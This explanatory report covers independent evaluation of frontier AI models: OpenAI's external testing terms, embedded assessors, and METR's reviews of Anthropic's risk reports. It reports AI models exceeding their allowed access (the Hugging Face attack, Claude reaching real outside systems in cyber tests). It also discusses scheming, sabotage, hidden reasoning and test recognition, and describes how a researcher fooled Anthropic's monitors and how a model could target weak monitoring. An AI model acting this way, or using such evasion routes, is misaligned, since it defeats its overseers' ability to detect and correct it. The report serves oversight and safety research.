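Outside researchers can't check the 61.3% figure by downloading the test images and rerunning the classifier. Even an organisation with access would struggle to measure recall, because OpenAI tells users of its moderation tools never to submit known abuse material. A risk test like this would earn no point for reproducibility under the Stanford transparency index's rules, even though publishing the images would be a crime.

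Some parts of the test are easier to check than others:

| Check | Who could do it | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Run the classifier on confirmed abuse images | A body with legal authority to hold and test them | Recall, including by age and race |
| Run it on lawful images | Any outside group that OpenAI approves for testing | The false positive rate |
| Review and count its flags | Platforms that use it | Precision on their own traffic |

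The first check is the most important and the hardest to arrange. An organization that already holds the images could run several companies' classifiers on its own computers and publish only the scores, so no image would leave its control. The developers should not have seen the test images. NCMEC has the expertise, but it helped build OpenAI's classifier, so a different organization would be more independent. Testing on a collection from another country could also show whether the results depend on NCMEC's data.

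Testing for false positives doesn't require illegal material. A group could collect beach photographs, medical pictures, lawful adult images and ordinary family albums, then count how many the classifier flags. If the true rate were 0.1%, 100,000 such images would produce about 100 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% of its true value. The group would have to report the rate for each kind of picture separately, because the average could be low even if the classifier often flagged, say, pictures of children in swimming pools.

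Platforms could also publish how many images they scanned, what threshold they used, how many images they flagged and how many of those flags reviewers confirmed. Totals of reports to hotlines are a poor substitute because, as ROOST notes, they can rise when more companies start looking, even if the amount of abuse has not changed.

In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarking of CSAM detection systems. ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of these tools. Because ROOST distributes software that works with OpenAI's classifier, its results for that classifier would be more convincing if another organisation also checked them.

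## OpenAI's system cards: outside testers and who controls their findings

Since GPT-4, outside organisations have tested OpenAI's models before release, and OpenAI reports many of their results in its system cards. Readers tend to trust these results more than the company's own because they come from outside the company. But OpenAI decides how much the testers see, reviews what they publish about unreleased models and has the final say over the text of the card.

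### How an outside result reaches a card

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's usual terms. Testers first sign a non-disclosure agreement. By default, they get a model that OpenAI intends to release. When a test needs more, OpenAI may also provide:

- early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training
- the model's raw written reasoning, which can reveal a deception that its answers hide
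- a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one

A helpful-only model is important for testing dangerous subjects. If the ordinary version refuses every question about pathogens, a tester learns that the refusals work but not how much information the model could provide without them.

Some outside contributions are not independent tests. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biology experts tried their own scenarios and filled in surveys about how much the model would help a novice. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method for estimating how dangerous the model could become if criminals trained it further. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat that work. OpenAI published which of the reviewers' recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

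Outside testers often have little time. The longest continuous access any outside group had to GPT-5 before its release was between two and three weeks, according to the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The outside tests also finished after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company, so they could affect the public release but not the decision to let staff start using the model.

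OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers may publish non-commercial research, but only with OpenAI's prior written approval. The contracts treat the outputs of any unreleased model version as confidential, so a group that tested an unreleased early checkpoint may need permission to publish the results even after the finished model is on sale. In one excerpt, the terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester could not freely tell readers what conditions it had worked under. Another excerpt lifts most confidentiality duties after two years, by which time several newer models will probably have replaced the one tested.

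OpenAI describes its review of outside testers' reports as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has approved detailed reports for publication by METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) and the security firm Irregular. But OpenAI could also use its right of approval to delay or block a report.

OpenAI writes its own summary of the outside testers' findings for the system card, and the testers check it for factual accuracy. OpenAI may also include excerpts that both sides have agreed on. If they disagree about what belongs in the card, OpenAI decides.

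OpenAI offers all its testers payment, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline it. Payment never depends on the result, but a group that hopes to be invited back still has some reason to soften its criticism.

### What a short summary can leave out

Testers who check a summary for accuracy will catch false statements, but they may have no way to get omitted findings added. Suppose an outside group has two weeks to test whether a model deceives its operators. In 500 trials, it sees clear deception in four. In another 30, the model behaves well but seems to have noticed it was being tested. The group also asks for the final version's reasoning and does not get it.

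The card could truthfully state that an outside group "observed deception in fewer than 1% of trials" even if the group's own report gave a possible range of 0.8% to 6.8%, depending on how the model would have behaved in those 30 trials if it had not noticed. The group might add that two weeks was too short and that the missing reasoning could have settled the matter.

The tester's report can also have gaps, because the testers may not know what OpenAI changed between the checkpoint they saw and the released model, or what its internal tests found. OpenAI said in its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave outside groups both early checkpoints and final candidates for its o3 model, so an evaluator should check which version each result describes. In the same answers, OpenAI said it reports outside findings in system cards "where possible and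 relevant", which leaves it to judge what is relevant.

Some testers publish enough for readers to compare their findings with the system card. METR released a full report on GPT-5. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's tests for individual system cards, including the one for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Apollo looked for strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal it has picked up from its instructions or surroundings. It compared Sol with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints. A reader with both documents can check whether the card includes those comparisons and repeats the testers' doubts as well as their conclusion.

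### Testing terms at eight companies

The Future of Life Institute also compared how eight companies worked with outside testers on one recent model each.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo | Early versions of the model | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
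| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Up to a helpful-only model, for two to three weeks at most | Pre-release work needs approval; tests run independently on the released model do not |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Model with safety filters off, for three to five weeks at most | Google's staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Up to a helpful-only model, for more than five weeks | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
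| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Up to a helpful-only model, with no limit on the number of queries | Testers may publish after release without approval |

For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of such testing.

Much of this comes from the companies' own survey answers. xAI reported generous terms but named no testers, so nobody can ask them to confirm those terms. Z.ai's terms on publication are the most permissive in the table, but its tester belongs to a government ministry, which may have its own reasons for publishing or withholding a result.

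Google's testers chose their own methods and gave Google their analyses and raw data. Google's staff then rated how serious the problems were and wrote the reports, so the conclusions drawn from the testers' observations are Google's. Anthropic also wrote its own summary of its testers' findings. OpenAI is the only company in the comparison that explicitly reported having the final say over its card, though this may be more because it answered more fully than because its rule is stricter.

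xAI, Google and Z.ai reported that they neither log nor retain outside testers' tests, although Google's testers sometimes agree to share theirs. OpenAI offers not to keep records if testers request it and it is technically feasible. These policies protect the testers' questions, which a developer could otherwise store and later use to train a model.

The institute compared these terms with the European Union's code of practice. Signatories to the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. They must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission.

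### Whether companies act on the findings

A published finding is of limited use if the developer ignores it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for public evidence of what companies did next. Stephen Casper, who led the first AI Agent Index, and three colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings and narrowed them down:

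| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Adverse results that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk results with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

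Companies had publicly responded to only 25 of the 179 most serious findings, or 14%. The researchers also found that 40 of the 211 adverse results had influenced policy, but only one had led to binding action.

The figure of 154 may include cases in which a company quietly fixed the problem. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company publicly credited the finding. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors could produce such cases, because they give developers time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Unless the company then credits the assessors, outsiders cannot tell that the assessors' work led to the fix.

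Developers could easily improve on this by publishing a list of outside findings with the action they took on each, much as OpenAI did with the recommendations on gpt-oss. Casper and his colleagues, who compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, go further and recommend formal procedures that require companies to respond and let someone verify the fix.

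### Four groups inside OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three reasons why such tests miss serious risks. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

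On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later the company published its principles for outside assessors. In them, OpenAI asks assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of a particular activity adequately. According to Constantin, assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception.

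OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Evidence it will use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, discussions with researchers |
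| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and fix faults | The models' internal workings, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Samples of checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |

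According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and has preliminarily agreed to a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's findings, unlike the other testers', are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is not an audit.

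Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

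Transluce controls the text of its report, with two limits. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce staff will have access to at least one such model.

The ban on reporting about internal models is the more serious limit, because the Hugging Face attack involved models of this kind. California's law does not fill the gap, since the risk summaries that developers send the state about internal use are confidential. The complete report does go to a body with authority at OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to it. But the committee is part of OpenAI, so its oversight is no substitute for a public report.

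OpenAI and Transluce give rather different impressions of the programme. OpenAI says assessors may receive resources such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on the needs of each assessment. Transluce warns that its own access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Both can be accurate, because an assessor may not get everything on OpenAI's list. Readers need an assessor's own account to find out what that assessor could see.

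### Apollo's right to describe its limits

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports, one on what training rewards and one on testing, internal use and detection. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo be allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and calls these permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

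OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

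Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. Apollo could check the monitoring records for a gap and, if it finds one, report it, subject to redaction. If Apollo lacks those records, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the employee's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo could write that OpenAI would not confirm information relevant to Apollo's assessment of monitoring, which makes the conclusion less certain. Readers would not learn what the employee said, but they would know that the report had not ruled out a problem with monitoring.

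Without a right to disclose gaps in what the assessors were shown, "we found no evidence of sabotage" could mean either that they searched thoroughly or that they never saw the relevant records. This right is an improvement on the contract excerpt that made the agreement's own terms confidential, but Apollo can only describe gaps that it knows about. If nobody tells Apollo about a monitoring failure and the records are outside its scope, it will have nothing to disclose.

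### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Two days after the announcement, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages on Slack.

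Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the people an assessor most needs to hear from, because an employee with a complaint about a manager may not want the company to know about the meeting. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees can point out what assessors are missing.

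Recent dismissals may make staff even more cautious. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

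OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and can request an official statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some limits, since its messages and source code contain trade secrets and a leaked security flaw could help attackers. But Altman made his promise without these qualifications. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it does not fulfil the promise.

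In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how much Apollo would see. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks were continuing. Apollo had already said that the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

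The scope matters so much because of the four claims that Apollo is supposed to assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A single counterexample could disprove any of the first three claims, but confirming them takes broad evidence. Suppose training has ten stages and one of them accidentally rewards subversion. An assessor who sees one stage at random will miss the problem nine times out of ten. An assessor with access to part of one model's training would also learn very little about how staff use other models. According to Faisal, Nightingale concluded that the access on offer was "insufficient to assess the claims", which seems right if Meinke's description is correct. The talks were still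 going on in early December, so OpenAI could widen the scope.

### What evaluators should disclose about themselves

Readers also need to know about the people who run a test. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed that evaluators publish six kinds of background information with their results. They found that most existing evaluation reports omitted important context, such as conflicts of interest and the level of access to the model. Transluce's announcement already covers much of their list:

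| Audit card item | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | A nonprofit that takes no payment for the pilot, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Scope | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment after the main phase of training |
| Methodology | A review of the tests' scope and quality, partly with Transluce's own tools; details to follow in the report |
| Access to resources | Six weeks, a handful of models, selected internal tests and raw reasoning |
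| Integrity of the process | OpenAI decides on extra access and may request redactions; Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined |
| Review of the findings | Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, which gets the full report |

Transluce also plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If all four assessors used the same standard, readers could compare their access directly.

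The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), covers the test itself in more detail. The institute asks evaluators to report at least the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. If another model grades the answers, evaluators should publish that model's version and instructions, and explain how far people checked its grades.

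The guidance also recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. A short summary in a system card may include the score but omit the interval.

ISED accepts that evaluators should withhold some material, such as questions about weapons, details of successful attacks on safeguards, and test questions that developers could train on. It suggests varying the detail by audience, so the public could receive a general description while governments and the developer receive the sensitive parts. These omissions are meant to prevent misuse and protect the tests, but OpenAI's terms also allow redactions to protect the company's confidential information. An evaluator's report should state which kind of reason applied to each omission, because removing evidence that a safeguard failed may mainly protect the company rather than the public.

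### The case for auditing private evidence

A developer cannot safely publish everything about its security, and few readers could interpret millions of training records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that independent auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Their four levels of assurance range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive the auditors. Readers could then see how thoroughly a conclusion had been checked, even without seeing the evidence.

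Similarly, investors can read a financial auditor's opinion without inspecting the company invoices it is based on. AI auditing still lacks common standards and oversight by regulators, both of which financial auditing has, and OpenAI chooses its assessors and negotiates the terms with each of them. Several of the proposal's authors work for METR and Apollo, which could expect more work if companies adopted it.

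Auditors would still need enough staff, and companies would have to take their findings seriously. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The Belfer Center's results suggest that influence may be the hardest of these to secure.

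METR tried one version of this approach with several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participant, including OpenAI, gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public one about all of them. The public report could draw on evidence that no system card contains, but METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

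## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, or parts of them, at least five times since October 2025. For one review of the August 2026 report, it had only the report itself to work from. For another, its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

### How the August 2026 report argues

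Anthropic published the report on 14 August and assessed its models as they stood on 15 July. The report considers three threats: misalignment, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons.

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic assesses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation will use that access to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen, including a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of its successors, copying itself to outside computers or distorting decisions in a major government. The assessment mainly covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall.

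Anthropic makes its case in eight numbered claims, most of which estimate one part of a calculation of expected harm. It distinguishes misalignment that staff have already seen, unknown misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm.

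| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since staff have seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, affects nearly everything | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, appears in certain situations | Rated together with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

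Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the important dangers, and Claim 8 is that the risk from someone making a model misaligned on purpose is low.

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. This claim supports most of the others. Anthropic often reasons that it would have noticed severe misalignment and has not seen any. That reasoning holds only if the models can't hide severe misalignment.

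Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of unknown, pervasive misalignment is 1% and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it is 30%, so the chance of harm is 0.3%. If models can hide what they are doing, both figures are too low, because tests and safeguards will miss the problem. Raising the figures to 10% and 80% makes the chance of harm 8%, about 27 times as high.

Anthropic gives some claims much more support than others. It spends about twelve pages on Claim 3, arguing that earlier models trained in similar ways did not turn out severely misaligned, and that when its researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, the results were easy to spot. It also considers its tests thorough enough to give any serious problem many chances to appear. Claim 6, on whether safeguards would stop a thoroughly misaligned model, gets less than a page. Anthropic is confident about this worst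 case mostly because it believes the case won't arise.

Part of Claim 5 is a four-step argument: a model trying to cause harm would probably have to try several times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, staff would detect at least one, and they could then prevent the damage. If each of ten attempts had an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be 89%. But a model that knew where the monitoring was weak could make all ten attempts there.

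Anthropic also names four ways its assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report includes a short review by Claude of the assessment. The review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but a model's opinion of its own danger is weak evidence about whether it is hiding anything.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the only other rating that rose was for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, because of the gap in Anthropic's filters.

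Anthropic thought the evidence on misalignment could still plausibly support "very low", so the change seems to reflect lower confidence rather than the discovery of a specific new danger.

METR had several reasons to be less confident by August. OpenAI's experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, which weakened METR's argument that severe misalignment is unlikely unless someone trains a model to have it. The UK AI Security Institute had also reported unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

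On 30 July Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All three happened during cybersecurity tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Claude may therefore have believed the targets were simulated, which makes the incidents ambiguous evidence of misalignment.

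In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing more than it had to. The disclosures include a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and training in which grading put pressure on the models' written reasoning. This pressure bears directly on Claim 1, because a model whose reward depends on how its reasoning looks may learn to leave some of its thinking out.

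### What METR concluded in October

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". METR had taken on the work before Anthropic announced fuller access for outside evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after feedback from the company, including an improvement to their methodology, but kept all of their conclusions.

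Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. A model might pose little risk because it has no harmful aims, because safeguards would stop it, or because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities.

METR's other work helps explain this preference. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that METR had not seen any public model solve, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions. On an open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A model with these weaknesses would probably also struggle to carry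 out a long, secret plan without making a mistake that someone noticed.

Even this evidence is limited, because the tasks were too easy to show where the model's abilities end. METR wanted more time, tests and information before giving a more confident answer.

METR found the safeguards less reassuring. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the risk report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

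METR had already tested that monitoring. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and had disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost at once, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. This protection depends on models continuing to plan in writing that monitors can read.

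Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would usually produce it too. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, then runs tests that clear 95% of safe models and finds nothing wrong.

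| Share of misaligned models that the tests also clear (invented) | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 8.6% |

In the last row, the evaluator has learned almost nothing, even though the model passed every test.

The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities weakens with each new model. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic's first claim was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. None of the eight claims in the August report is like that, although part of Claim 4 is that current models could not yet do everything a catastrophe would require. If METR is right that limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, Anthropic's tests and safeguards will have to improve before its models become more capable.

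### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting the argument for it

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but called the case for it inadequate. These judgments are consistent, because a poor argument can have a true conclusion, and a reviewer may have better reasons to believe that conclusion than those in the report.

METR made this distinction most clearly in its review of the February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this argument rested largely on a survey of 16 employees about their use of the model and on unpublished evidence.

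Sixteen people are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if they had been a random sample and had all given the reassuring answer, as many as 17% of staff might still have disagreed. METR (2026) also criticised the survey's wording and limited answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic's argument also had a gap, because AI could greatly speed up research, and add to the danger, long before it automated research completely.

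METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the necessary work, and nobody had publicly reported it automating research in any key field.

Reviewers need to judge both a report's conclusion and the argument for it, because developers reuse their arguments. A survey of 16 people that happened to support the right answer for Opus 4.6 could support the wrong one for its successor. By then, the outside evidence that justified the conclusion about Opus 4.6 might be out of date.

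Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR also wrote an updated review. METR recommended the original review to readers because it covers the report as METR first received it. A reader who saw only the corrected report might conclude that Anthropic's argument had been good from the start.

### From the pilot to high access

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the first of these reviews, covered the pilot report of October 2025, in which Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic provided METR with an unredacted draft, its own internal review, sample data from its alignment tests and interviews with key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions and to say whether anyone at the company had raised concerns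 as a whistleblower about the report or the documents behind it.

METR sorted its disagreements by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to affect the main conclusion, a significant one added real uncertainty about a particular claim, and a critical one was likely to affect the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them before publishing. METR found no critical issues and agreed with the overall conclusion.

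METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden motives. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might act on bad aims almost by instinct, without writing any reasoning down. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, but the same worry also underlies its later doubts about whether Anthropic's tests would detect misalignment.

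Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions to the pilot report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement. METR found the cuts small and the reasons justified. When METR asked for a summary of one important redaction, about the difference in computing power between two models, Anthropic added more detail.

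In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6, again after seeing an unredacted version. METR's access has varied a good deal since the pilot, and so has the amount it could publish:

| Work | What METR saw | What readers did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, other internal documents, written answers and interviews | Small parts of Anthropic's report |
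| Assessment of four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models and private information from each company | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Material from the internal report; nothing removed from METR's review |
| Assessment of AI-assisted research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of access to data and staff | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

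In its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (second row), METR could assure readers that it had marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. A reviewer can therefore have high access without readers missing the most important evidence, although the subject in November (last row) was more commercially sensitive.

### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

On 5 November METR published two documents about automated R&D at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) evaluates what the company had written on the subject in August.

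METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also had data on training, computing power, internal models and the company's forecasts. METR called this access unprecedented, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

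METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines benchmark results into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

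Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D is reached when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI assisted the work. Anthropic changed this threshold after the February report. In the public version of its August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News stories such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this.

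The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

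The public statement may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates, and readers had no way to know how close the figure was. An early-warning threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare, so they need to know when a figure comes close to it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the November assessment and Anthropic's rules that the company had crossed it by then.

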